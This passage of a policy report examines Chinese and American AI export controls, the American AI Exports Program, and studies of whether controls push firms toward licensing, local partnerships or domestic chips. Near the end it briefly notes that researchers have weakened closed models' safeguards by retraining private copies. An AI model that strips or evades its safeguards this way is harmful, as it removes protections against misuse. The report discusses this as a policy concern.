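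Developers that want to publish a covered model would use an automatic export licence, which the Ministry of Commerce says would involve little more than filing a form. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for developers to release large models before the final rule, but if the automatic procedure works as promised, they would gain little by hurrying. Most Chinese developers keep their training data and training code private even when they publish weights, and a foreign partner that wanted those materials would still be asking for restricted technology.

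The ministry explained that treatment under the draft depends on whether restricted technology leaves China, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. The table shows how this applies to a model that meets one of the three tests.

| How a foreign customer gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access over the network, through an app or another company's software | No export licence |
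| A lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| Weights that are already public | No export licence |
| Weights the developer publishes in future | Automatic export licence |
| A copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic export licence possible |
| Joint research using foreign resources | Automatic export licence |
| Unpublished weights installed on the customer's servers | Export licence |
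| A technology licence for unpublished weights, code or training methods | Export licence |

The last two rows describe deals a government might want if it hoped to run a leading closed model under its own control. They are also close to Zhipu's main business, although the controls would not cover its published models. Joint research gets easier treatment, so a local partnership may fare better than a plain technology licence if officials accept it as research and not as disguised delivery of the technology. The ministry also promises more support for exports needed for capacity-building between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted.

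### A control that starts with the technology licence

The United States first controlled finished chips and the technology behind them, and only later tried to control remote use. Beijing's draft restricts the transfer of the technology but not remote use of Chinese models. According to Akin, the ministry has also said that products made with the listed technologies are not controlled. Under this catalogue, a Chinese company could export a finished AI chip freely but would need an export licence to license its design.

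For a Chinese supplier, this reverses the usual argument for substitution. The developer of a covered closed model can sell access without permission but must apply for permission to license the weights. In terms of the earlier worked example, only the sale is certain to go ahead, so the control pushes the developer toward direct supply.

Foreign buyers also have reason to be careful, because licensing is not a dependable way around export controls when the licensor's government can restrict the licence too. A European company that lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June would be largely protected from another cutoff if it locally hosted a Chinese model with public weights, since nobody could switch it off from abroad. If the weights were not public, the company would need Beijing's permission to receive the model, and perhaps again for each update.

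The draft's treatment of biomedicine suggests that the ministries considered whether to treat licences differently from sales. They propose to prohibit the sale of certain gene-therapy platforms but would let a Chinese company license the same platforms abroad while keeping ownership. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that a broad exclusive licence may be hard to tell from a sale. The ministries included no such general exception for AI technology licences.

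### Competing readings of Beijing's purpose

The Ministry of Commerce gives safety as its first reason for the proposed export controls. Its spokesperson said that terrorists or criminals could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that China wanted to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Some entries in the draft fit this reason well. For example, it prohibits the export of AI systems that write malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, and it restricts the export of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

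The rule for large models doesn't fit the explanation that Beijing mainly fears dangerous people obtaining them. Its three tests measure size and rank, and a developer that wants to publish a covered model's weights worldwide automatically gets an export licence. If that fear were the main concern, publication should be the hardest channel to approve.

Others see the draft as protecting China's lead. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) call it a routine update to keep core technology from leaving the country, now that China exports technology as well as importing it. 南风窗 describes a new stage in which "technology sovereignty" comes first. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that the choice of AI, solar power and biotechnology, where China has a growing edge, went beyond routine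 maintenance. ChinaTalk divides the AI entries into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect state security, and quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping linked the two.

A third view is that China is retaliating. 世界新聞網, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, presents the draft as a counter to American chip restrictions. The ministry denies that the draft is aimed at any country. Its contents only modestly support the retaliation theory, because American developers have little need to license Chinese models and can use the published ones anyway. However, the draft does give Beijing controls it can tighten or relax in later negotiations.

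The registration rules suggest a narrower aim of keeping companies and unpublished methods in Chinese hands. Three of the four triggers concern ownership, licensing and control, the points at which China could lose a company like Manus. Open publication is compatible with this aim because a developer that publishes its weights still keeps its engineers, training code and next model in China. The ministries may also want information before they decide how strict to be. According to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), which reprints the ministry's answers, one purpose of registration is to learn how much demand exists to export these technologies.

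The ministry emphasizes safety, but the details it asks exporters to register are the deal's parties, destination, use and value. According to ChinaTalk, the form also asks for the technology's secrecy grade. An official could not tell from this information whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous capabilities or whether the foreign customer had safeguards against misuse.

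## The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025, two months after the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump's Executive Order 14320 told the department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days. Consortia of companies would propose "full-stack" packages containing everything a foreign buyer needs to run AI, from the chips to the finished application, and the government would promote the packages it selected. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), is meant to preserve American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

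The department launched the programme that October and asked in the Federal Register (2025) for comments on how to run it. Its International Trade Administration (ITA), which promotes exports while BIS restricts them, took applications from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It received 78, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

On 16 November 2026, the day BIS released its remote access rule, the department announced the first 33 consortia. The department now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, as *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports. The 33 consortia have 19 lead companies, because some companies lead several. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* lists among them Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, which sells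 software for storing and analysing data.

ITA let applicants choose their target countries. Each applicant had to name at least one country or regional bloc and describe the foreign competition there, but did not need to have a buyer.

### The five layers

The International Trade Administration set the rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A package must cover five layers, and the rules on who may supply them differ by layer.

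| Layer | What it includes | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services | A foreign company may be the largest supplier only with special approval |
| 2. Data systems | Tools to collect, clean and label data | Companies with no ties to a "country of concern" |
| 3. Models | Large general models or specialised ones | Companies at least 51% American-owned, with exceptions |
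| 4. Security | Protection for the models, data and equipment | Same as layer 2 |
| 5. Applications | Products for healthcare, education, defence, government and other uses | Same as layer 2 |

The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Companies based in or controlled by those countries cannot join a consortium or work for one as a subcontractor or local partner. Applicants must also disclose any hardware from such companies.

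For hardware as a whole, ITA presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. The definition does not mention design, so a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan may add less to the American share than one might expect from its brand. The threshold does not automatically qualify or disqualify a package, and ITA may ask the applicant to adjust the mix.

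The exceptions for models mostly concern open weights. A consortium can include a foreign open-weight model if an American-owned company adapts, secures and supports it. A French model could qualify that way, but a model from a Chinese developer cannot. ITA does not explain how it treats a model that someone outside China built on Chinese weights, such as the UAE's K2 Think.

### Lead companies and foreign members

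All 33 consortia are "pre-set", meaning they are standing teams that offer a complete package to any suitable buyer. From 30 November 2026, companies can also apply as "on-demand" consortia, which form around one foreign deal and supply only the layers it needs.

Every pre-set consortium has an "anchor member", which assembles the team, submits the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with experience selling abroad, and a US subsidiary of a foreign company does not qualify. It need not make the chips or the model, so a security company such as Palo Alto Networks can lead a package. The largest supplier in each of the other layers must also be a member.

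Foreign companies can join. In exceptional cases, ITA lets a foreign company be the largest hardware supplier or provide the model, and calls it a "National Champion Enterprise", a status that applies only in the company's home country. A Japanese developer could put its own model into a package for Japan, but could not use this status to sell the model in Indonesia.

The term is easy to confuse with another plan. According to IT之家, the Wall Street Journal has reported that the administration wants to name more than 25 "AI National Champions", possibly including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, to help American companies win customers abroad.

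### What selection brings

American officials show foreign governments and companies a menu of the selected packages. They may also introduce a consortium to buyers, lobby for it and direct it to federal financing, which under the executive order can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. Officials provide one or more of these benefits when they consider doing so to be in the national interest.

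BIS gives priority to a selected consortium's export licence applications, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*. The priority covers only applications linked to the consortium's package, so a chipmaker doesn't get it for sales it makes on its own. ITA does not guarantee export licence approval or financing.

The buyer has no guarantee of continued access either, because the US government can restrict one layer of the package after the sale, as it did with Claude Fable 5 while ITA was still taking applications.

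### A sale worked through

A pre-set consortium can apply without a buyer, so its selection does not determine what a foreign partner will own or learn. ITA asked applicants only to outline who would build, own and operate the equipment. The companies will set the remaining terms in each contract.

Suppose an American cloud company leads a package for hospitals in a friendly country. The rules would allow at least three quite different arrangements.

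| Arrangement | What the local side owns | What it operates | What its staff learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health ministry rents everything | Its data, and perhaps the land | The hospital application | How to use the application |
| A local telecoms company buys the servers | The chips and the building | The data centre, with American support | Installation and maintenance |
| A local developer supplies the model as a National Champion Enterprise | The model | The model, on American hardware | How to run its model on that hardware |

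The local side gets the most equipment under the second arrangement. It keeps the most independence under the third, because it already knows how to build a model. None of the arrangements requires the consortium to teach anyone to design chips or train models. ITA describes local partners as companies that install, integrate and maintain the technology or train its users. Applicants could omit both local partners and training plans from their proposals.

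The American content test can even count against local suppliers. Say the hardware costs $500 million:

- chips and servers cost $300 million, of which 45 per cent is American content, or $135 million;
- networking and storage cost $100 million, of which 70 per cent is American, or $70 million;
- cooling and power equipment costs $100 million, of which 60 per cent is American, or $60 million.

The American share is $265 million, or 53 per cent. If the consortium buys the cooling and power equipment from a manufacturer in the customer's country instead, the share falls to 41 per cent and the package loses the presumption in its favour. The consortium could still make its case to the department, but the presumption gives it a reason to limit local companies to installation and services.

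### Bundling and local partnership

Priority review of export licences could change how companies sell, although the programme promotes direct exports and rented computing and so seems unlikely to shift them toward licensing and local partnerships. Suppose a sale is worth 100 to a chipmaker and loses 2 for every month it waits for an export licence. If joining a consortium brings priority review that cuts the wait from six months to two, the review is worth 8, and the chipmaker gains by joining if that costs less than 8. Priority review is worth nothing for sales to a country where chips need no export licence.

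If companies join consortia mainly because of export controls, most packages should go to countries where chips need an export licence, such as Saudi Arabia. Packages aimed at Germany or Japan would suggest that companies join for the financing and the lobbying instead. The priority will also be worth less as more consortia share it, and ITA has set no limit on their number.

The November rule cannot explain the first 33 packages, because the companies had applied by the end of June, but it may affect how consortia use them. In Malaysia and the other four countries with the new licence requirement, a consortium can avoid the requirement by letting an American member own the data centre, or it can sell the chips to a local owner and rely on priority review.

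The programme clearly rewards bundling, mostly among American companies. A chipmaker, a model developer and a security company can form a partnership to sell together without including anyone from the customer's country. The rules encourage local partnerships most directly through the National Champion exception. The U.S. government can also allow chip exports to a foreign country without a consortium. In November 2026, it agreed with Qatar's government to allow exports worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

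### Would the companies have made these deals anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could become a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. They want the government to treat it as economic statecraft. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, makes a similar argument about ITA's rules. It predicts that "commercial gravity" will draw consortia to easy markets where they would have sold without the programme, and that political gravity will draw the programme to deals that officials and well-connected companies favour.

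ITA's rules partly address the criticism. An application is generally stronger if it targets a market with real demand, where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But the department can select a package for any foreign market, and applicants do not have to show that they would fail without help. Large cloud companies already sell computing, models, security and applications together, so some packages may consist largely of existing products.

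The government argues that American companies face state-backed competitors and do better with their own government's support. William Kimmitt, the under secretary who runs ITA, said the programme would support American jobs and help build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, agrees that the government has diplomatic and regulatory tools that companies lack, but considers the programme's funding modest and doubts that officials can strike deals in every market.

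Another think tank, CNAS (2025), proposed a way to reconcile the two positions. The programme would be open to all markets but spend its limited money in "swing markets", which are strategically important countries where private companies may invest too little. ITA's call for proposals did not include a list of swing markets. A government loan for a data centre in a poorer country, made after commercial lenders had refused, would be a good sign that the programme made a difference, unlike an introduction to a rich buyer already in talks with Microsoft.

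The department selected only 33 of the 78 applications in the first round, but that does not answer Winter-Levy and Tawil, because a deal can serve the national interest and still need no help. A better test would be to follow the applicants that the department turned down. If they win similar contracts in the same countries, selection probably made little difference. The comparison would be rough, since the selected groups may have been stronger to begin with, and in late November 2026 it was too early to make it.

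The problem may be clearer with on-demand consortia, which form around a specific opportunity. By the time one exists, a buyer and seller may already have agreed on most of the terms.

### Safety in the selection criteria

Every package includes a separate security layer. The lead company must describe how the consortium will protect privacy and secure the software and AI systems, and which American or comparable cybersecurity standards it will meet. ITA mentions two publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a general framework for managing cybersecurity risks and a set of minimum security and privacy controls for information systems.

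Applicants must also describe how they comply with export controls and identify any products, destinations or uses that might raise national security concerns. They could leave out end users, whom a standing consortium may not know yet. Checks on the customer therefore come later, and the seller is mainly responsible for them when no export licence is needed.

ITA does not require applicants to evaluate their models for dangers such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to have safeguards against misuse such as fraud, or to report incidents in which their models cause harm. The reasons for refusal in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs* include failing the ownership rules, a criminal investigation over export controls and weak cybersecurity, but not unsafe models. Officials could consider model safety under "other risk-mitigation considerations", but applicants cannot know what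 evidence would satisfy them.

Supporters expect the exports to spread good practice. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that a country building its hospitals or power grid on American AI adopts American standards of privacy, security and accountability by default. This is plausible for privacy and security, which ITA asks about. Whether safety standards come with a model depends on its developer, as with the OpenAI models sold through G42. If a smaller company has adapted an open-weight model for a foreign ministry, the package may come with no safety standards, and ITA does not ask whether the adaptation weakened the model's safeguards.

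## Do export controls cause the shift?

Only one of the seven cases clearly shows substitution: Chinese developers rented chips abroad that the controls kept them from buying.

| Case | Control | Date of the deal | New channel | Strongest rival explanation | Did the control cause the shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's Chinese partners | Refusal of Intel's export licence, 2014–15 | February 2016 | Technology licence and joint ventures | AMD needed cash | Probably not, though controls shaped what AMD licensed |
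| Imagination's Chinese customers | None on these customers at the time | From 2020 | Architectural licences, with disputed training | Lost revenue and the owners' plans for China | Not shown |
| Microsoft and G42 | Export licence requirement for the UAE, October 2023 | April 2024 | Investment and cloud partnership | Microsoft wanted new markets | Partly: it pushed G42 away from Chinese suppliers and shaped the terms |
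| Chinese developers in Southeast Asia | Ban on selling the best chips to Chinese companies | From February 2025 (ByteDance) | Remote access | Serving users outside China | Yes, at least for research |
| Anthropic's foreign customers | Letter of June 2026 | No deal known | None confirmed | National projects already under way | Not shown |
| Zhipu's business abroad | Entity List, January 2025 | From 2024, many dates unknown | Local offices, partnerships and installed models | It already sold this way in China | Unlikely |
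| American AI Exports Program | Export licence requirements for chips | First selections in November 2026 | Consortia, mostly of American companies | Financing and government lobbying | Too early to tell, and the rules reward bundling more than licensing |

In the AMD, Imagination and Zhipu cases, no control is known to have blocked a sale by the supplier that the deal then replaced.

The seven cases in the table cannot show how often controls lead to licensing, because they attracted attention when companies signed a deal or a government made news. A chipmaker that lost a Chinese customer and signed no replacement deal would be missing. Statistics on large numbers of companies are a better guide to what usually happens.

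### Other reasons to license or find a partner

Some governments let a foreign company into the market only if it works through a local one. China largely reserves the permits for running a public cloud for Chinese-controlled companies. Microsoft therefore licenses its Azure technology to 21Vianet, and Amazon works with Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia. In 2017 Amazon sold Sinnet some of its equipment to comply. These arrangements combine a technology licence with a local operator, much as an export control might lead companies to do, but they began years before the United States restricted AI chips. The Congressional Research Service says that China restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies become more capable.

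Apple had a similar problem with the iPhone's AI features. It offers OpenAI's ChatGPT in other countries, but OpenAI does not serve China, and a company needs official approval to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. No US export control then in force stopped Apple from offering an American model there.

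Many governments also want AI under national control whether or not their chip supply is threatened. In March 2024, ten months before the AI Diffusion Rule threatened to limit its chip imports, India approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion that included money for computing and for Indian models.

A supplier may also need money, as AMD did in 2016, or a route to customers. Intel paid $1.5 billion for 20 per cent of a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese chip group, according to Nikkei Asia's *China Aims to Shake U.S. Grip on Chip Design Tools* (2020). Foreign companies often make such investments to expand in China, but the investments do not always succeed. Intel's project with Unigroup's mobile chip unit to develop 5G modems ended after a year.

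If a partnership exists because of a host-country rule rather than export controls, it should also cover products that no export control restricts, and it should continue if the United States lifts its controls.

### Chip-design software after Huawei's listing

American makers of chip-design software offer a closer test than AMD, because an export control restricted their own sales. Engineers use this software, called electronic design automation (EDA), to check circuit designs for errors and turn them into files a factory can use. In 2020 four companies, Synopsys, Cadence, Mentor and Ansys, had about 90 per cent of the world market. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American suppliers could not give it updates or technical support without permission.

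Four months later Chieh Ni, a former vice president of Synopsys China, founded the company Amedac in Hefei, China. By November 2020 Synopsys owned more than 20 per cent of it, and the chairman of Synopsys's China business sat on the board. The other investors included a state-owned microelectronics institute. According to SEMI's *ESD Alliance Announces AMEDAC as a New Member of its Community* (2020), Amedac makes software for chip manufacturing. One product is for optical proximity correction, which adjusts circuit patterns to offset distortion when a factory prints them onto silicon.

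A source at a company that works with both Synopsys and Cadence told Nikkei Asia that Synopsys expected to lose market share in China because of the tensions with Washington, and wanted stakes in potential Chinese rivals. If the source is right, the listing made Synopsys more willing to back a Chinese competitor, because it expected to lose some sales there anyway.

But Synopsys had set up a $100 million fund for Chinese investments, including in design software, in 2017, two years before the listing. Cadence decided to build a centre in Nanjing the same year. Synopsys declined to say whether the fund was meant for investing in competitors. There is no report that Synopsys licensed technology to Amedac, so the stake is evidence of local investment, not licensing.

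The listing's effect on engineers is easier to see. A former Synopsys manager founded X-Epic in Nanjing in March 2020, and two Cadence veterans joined it that year. Another new company, Shanghai Hejian, hired a research executive who had spent almost two decades at Synopsys. A source at a Chinese chip developer said that few people had previously wanted to start a design-software company, but that customers now wanted local products. The control helped cause this transfer of know-how, which the American companies did not choose and earned no fee from.

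### What the statistical studies measure

Economists have studied what happens to customers, investment, patents and royalties after export controls. None of the studies described here measures AI technology licensing separately, but several show whether companies in general shift toward licensing and local partnerships.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, examined American suppliers with Chinese customers that BIS had put on one of its lists. They compared these suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that sold only to unlisted Chinese customers, from three years before each listing to three years after. Affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and began 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. They did not make up for the losses with new customers in the United States or allied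 countries. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to the comparison group.

The study counts supply relationships, not technology licences or joint ventures. But revenue includes licence fees and royalties, so if these suppliers did turn to licensing, it did not make up for the lost sales within three years. The retreat from unlisted customers is also evidence against a general move toward partnerships. Crosignani and colleagues attribute the retreat to fear of further controls and of customers reselling goods to listed companies, and those fears also give a supplier reason to avoid a joint venture.

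Patent applications are consistent with this. A company that plans to license an invention in China would normally want a Chinese patent, because anyone can use an unprotected invention once its details are public. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technology fields affected by US restrictions with unaffected fields. American applications to the Chinese patent office fell by 12 to 40 per cent in the affected fields, while applications from China and other countries did not fall significantly. Companies can license software and trade secrets without patents, so patent applications measure licensing only indirectly.

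Lam and Santacreu (2025), in *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, come closest to measuring licensing itself, because they study royalty payments between countries. They found royalties more sensitive than trade in goods to geopolitical distance (roughly, how far apart two countries are politically), especially where the law protects intellectual property poorly. In the July 2026 revision, they say only that royalties vary with distance differently from goods. In their model, political risk makes licensing contracts harder to enforce, so licensors change their prices, and less technology may spread.

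If the model is right, the same rivalry that leads a government to control exports also makes licensing riskier. But the royalty data cover technology in general, and the study does not track the effects of any single control. Total royalties can also stay level while fewer companies receive the technology, if each pays more.

Studies of investment have found mixed results. In *US export controls and the restructuring of global value chains*, Fukao and Deseatnicov study Japanese companies' subsidiaries in China. A one-standard-deviation increase in their index of export controls raised the probability that a subsidiary would leave by up to 2.52 percentage points, according to WorldECR (2025). Controls therefore reduced these companies' local involvement in China. The effect was strongest in telecommunications and electronics.

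Chinese companies, by contrast, invested more abroad. *How Export Controls Reshape China's Outward FDI* (Liu and Lu, 2026) compares industries hit by export controls against China with industries that never faced them. The value of Chinese investment abroad more than doubled in the affected industries, mostly in places where Chinese companies already had a presence. In Southeast Asia, they became 60 to 80 per cent more likely to invest in an industry at all. Host countries then imported more machinery and critical parts from China without exporting more of those parts to the United States, which suggests the companies were moving production and not just rerouting goods.

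That pattern fits the growth of Chinese-related computing in Malaysia, but Liu and Lu cover many industries and count investments whether or not they involve a local partner. They also found that the closer supply links with China ran through foreign-owned companies in the host countries rather than local ones, so local firms may learn very little from a new Chinese factory.

One study, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), deals with AI directly. It uses data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to track how often users copied projects related to large language models, compared with other projects, in the weeks around four US policy changes between August 2022 and December 2024. Copying a public project requires no negotiated licence or partnership, so the study measures developers' interest in open AI rather than a shift toward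 licensing or local partnerships. Even a rise in that interest is hard to attribute to the controls of October 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later and interest in language models would have risen sharply without any export controls.

### What happened when Washington relaxed a control

If a control caused a shift, lifting it should bring some business back. This test works best when companies expect the change to last and have time to respond. It works poorly for signed technology licences, because the customer keeps what it has learned.

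In January 2026 BIS began to review applications to export Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case, instead of presuming that it should refuse them. It still attached many conditions. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes BIS's requirements that the sales not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that Chinese buyers screen their own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. Mondaq (2026) adds that the computing power a company sends to China must be less than half of what it sells to American users. The day after the rule change, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on the way to foreign customers.

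The House Foreign Affairs Committee later disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 of these chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent's share was 150,000 chips, Alibaba's 75,000 and Baidu's 43,000. Even if all the chips were H200s, the less powerful of the two, their combined total processing performance would be more than ten times that of the cluster ByteDance reportedly planned in Malaysia. Deliveries on that scale would have been a good test of whether Chinese developers rent computing power abroad because they cannot buy the chips.

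Hardly any of the chips seem to have arrived. Nvidia had told Chinese customers that it hoped to start shipping H200s before mid-February, and it expected the first orders to total 40,000 to 80,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). By May about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had permission to buy, but none had received any chips, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. In July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. No one has published a total for deliveries.

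There is no sign that renting fell. Reports of ByteDance's plan for Malaysia appeared two months after the rule, and Aolani, the company ByteDance rents from, announced another expansion in September. But few H200s arrived, and the rule did not cover the Blackwell chips that ByteDance wanted, so buying remained restricted in practice. Nobody publishes a count of technology licences for AI chips in China, so a fall in licensing would be hard to detect. The approvals are therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that export controls cause the shift.

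Two reversals in 2025 provide slightly better evidence. In one, BIS told Cadence on 23 May that it needed an export licence to send certain design software to China, and Synopsys received a similar letter. Within a week, customers in mainland China could no longer download Cadence's software or a leading Siemens product, according to Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). The government lifted the control within about two months. No new licence or joint venture is known to have resulted, but companies had too little time to negotiate one.

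China's government also used its power over a merger to secure continued direct supply, without asking for a technology licence. Synopsys needed approval from the Chinese competition regulator to buy Ansys for $35 billion. The regulator agreed in July on condition that both companies honour their contracts with Chinese customers, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war China approves Synopsys acquisition Ansys after US lifts EDA ban* (2025).

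The other reversal, also in July 2025, concerned Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rules stopped it from selling better ones there. The H20 sold extremely well even though the H100 can be 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. The US government then blocked the H20 too, before allowing it again. Nvidia responded to the controls by redesigning its product and, when the new chip was blocked, pressing to resume sales. It is not known to have licensed a chip design to a Chinese company in the meantime.

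### Domestic chips, smuggling, efficiency and doing without

A Chinese developer that cannot buy the best chips can rent them, but it can also buy Chinese chips or design its own. The Korea Times reports that, until recently, Chinese companies used domestic chips mainly to run finished models and preferred Nvidia's for training. Now DeepSeek is reportedly training its next leading models on Huawei's chips, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that his company is training its next generation of Qwen models on chips it designed itself. A chip that a company designs for its own use involves no foreign licensor.

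Some companies break the rules instead. Cadence admitted that staff of its Chinese subsidiary knowingly supplied design technology to organisations on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology. The US government had cut off the university's supply of Intel chips in 2015. BIS fined Cadence $95 million. Illegal supply can give the recipient the same software and support as a lawful sale, so it reduces the need for a licensing deal and leaves no public trace of one.

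Developers can also do more with the chips they have. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China with slower links between chips. The controls gave DeepSeek's engineers a reason to work around those slower links. But training is expensive, so developers with unrestricted access to chips also try to use fewer of them, and it is hard to say how much of the reduction in chip time the controls caused.

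Finally, companies can do without the restricted chips. Even those that train specialised models do not need very powerful chips, according to Jia Zijian, the education technology founder quoted in The Korea Times. Export controls may hardly affect these companies, but a laboratory trying to match the best American models would have to train a smaller model or wait.

### The case that controls mostly produce self-supply

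The strongest evidence comes from an older control. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting sales to China of 77 categories of goods with possible military uses, then dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods before the rule took effect in 2007 with companies that had imported only goods from the 18 dropped categories.

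The companies that lost access increased their research spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods also filed more than four times as many patent applications related to those goods as before. The increases came quickly and grew over time.

Crosignani and colleagues found a similar response to more recent listings. Chinese companies that BIS listed lost American suppliers but found new Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. By March 2023, Huawei and several Chinese software companies had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and older generations, which are well behind the most advanced chips. Zhang Yi of iiMedia predicts that the move to domestic AI chips will become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software work well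 together.

One good objection is that BIS did not choose the 18 dropped categories at random. It considered their military value, how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold the same goods. If the dropped goods were easier to buy elsewhere, their importers had less reason to innovate even before the rule. Liu and colleagues did check their results with other methods. Another objection is that patents record the inventions companies claim but don't show whether their products work as well as the imports. China was also pursuing self-reliance before the AI chip controls, so the controls may have sped up a policy that would have continued without them.

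### The case that controls mostly bind

The same study of the 2007 rule, however, found that Chinese importers' purchases of the restricted goods fell by 89.5 per cent from the United States and by 55.4 per cent from the whole world, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of what the importers had lost. Higher research spending also does not always improve results. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* estimates that Entity List restrictions raised Chinese companies' research intensity by 16.58 per cent the following year, but had little or even negative effect on what their research produced.

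China has been slow to replace foreign chip design software. Fuller (2020) predicted in *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face* that Chinese tools were very unlikely to displace American ones within five years. Five years later, foreign companies still had about 70 per cent of the Chinese market, according to industry estimates in Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump as Synopsys, Cadence Weigh Impact*. Empyrean, the largest Chinese company in the field, had only about 5 per cent. Listing a company can also bring it closer to its own government. After BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List, its state-owned shareholder took control of the board, according to Tom's Hardware's *Empyrean Technology gives control to CEC after U.S. blacklisting*.

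For AI chips, the difficulty is production. In a letter, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, compared about 200,000 Huawei Ascend processors expected in 2025 with more than 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy that year. He also argued that Huawei's recent progress depended on a chip it obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next product would be worse because Chinese factories would have to make it. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* summarises the letter. Moolenaar supports strict controls, and his figures for 2025 rest partly on an estimate for the previous year, but Huawei could have doubled its output several times without closing the gap.

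The requests to ship 3.4 million American chips are further evidence of scarcity, because they came when Chinese buyers could already order domestic chips. The figure may overstate demand, since a supplier can apply to ship more than it expects to sell. Trump allowed sales of the H200 on the grounds that they would reduce demand for Chinese chips, which would happen only if many customers still preferred Nvidia's.

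The two cases differ partly in the length of time they cover. The data on the 2007 rule cover six years in which importers could adapt, while the controls on AI chips were only four years old in late 2026 and Washington kept changing them. The evidence so far favours the view that the chip controls limit the most demanding training while steadily enlarging the market for Chinese chips for other uses. Neither effect gives an American chipmaker much reason to license its designs, because the controls cover those designs as well as the chips, and a customer with a working design of its own has less need for a foreign one.

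Renting chips abroad has probably hidden some of the chip shortage. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could use domestic chips at home and still train its largest models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. If large rentals end after the February 2027 deadline and the next Chinese models keep improving at the same rate, the case for self-supply will be much stronger.

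## Do safety practices travel with the technology?

Whatever a company's reasons for licensing its technology or finding a local partner, the channel it chooses affects how much it can do if someone later misuses the technology.

### What the supplier can still do after the deal

A developer that hosts its own model keeps the most control. It can watch for misuse, change the safeguards for every user at once and close accounts. Anthropic used this control when it relaunched Fable 5 with a new classifier. But a careless developer may not take such steps, and no developer can take back answers its customers have already received.

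Some developers also let customers retrain a private copy of a hosted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that researchers have weakened the safeguards of closed models this way. But the developer still holds the retrained copy, so it can test and withdraw it.

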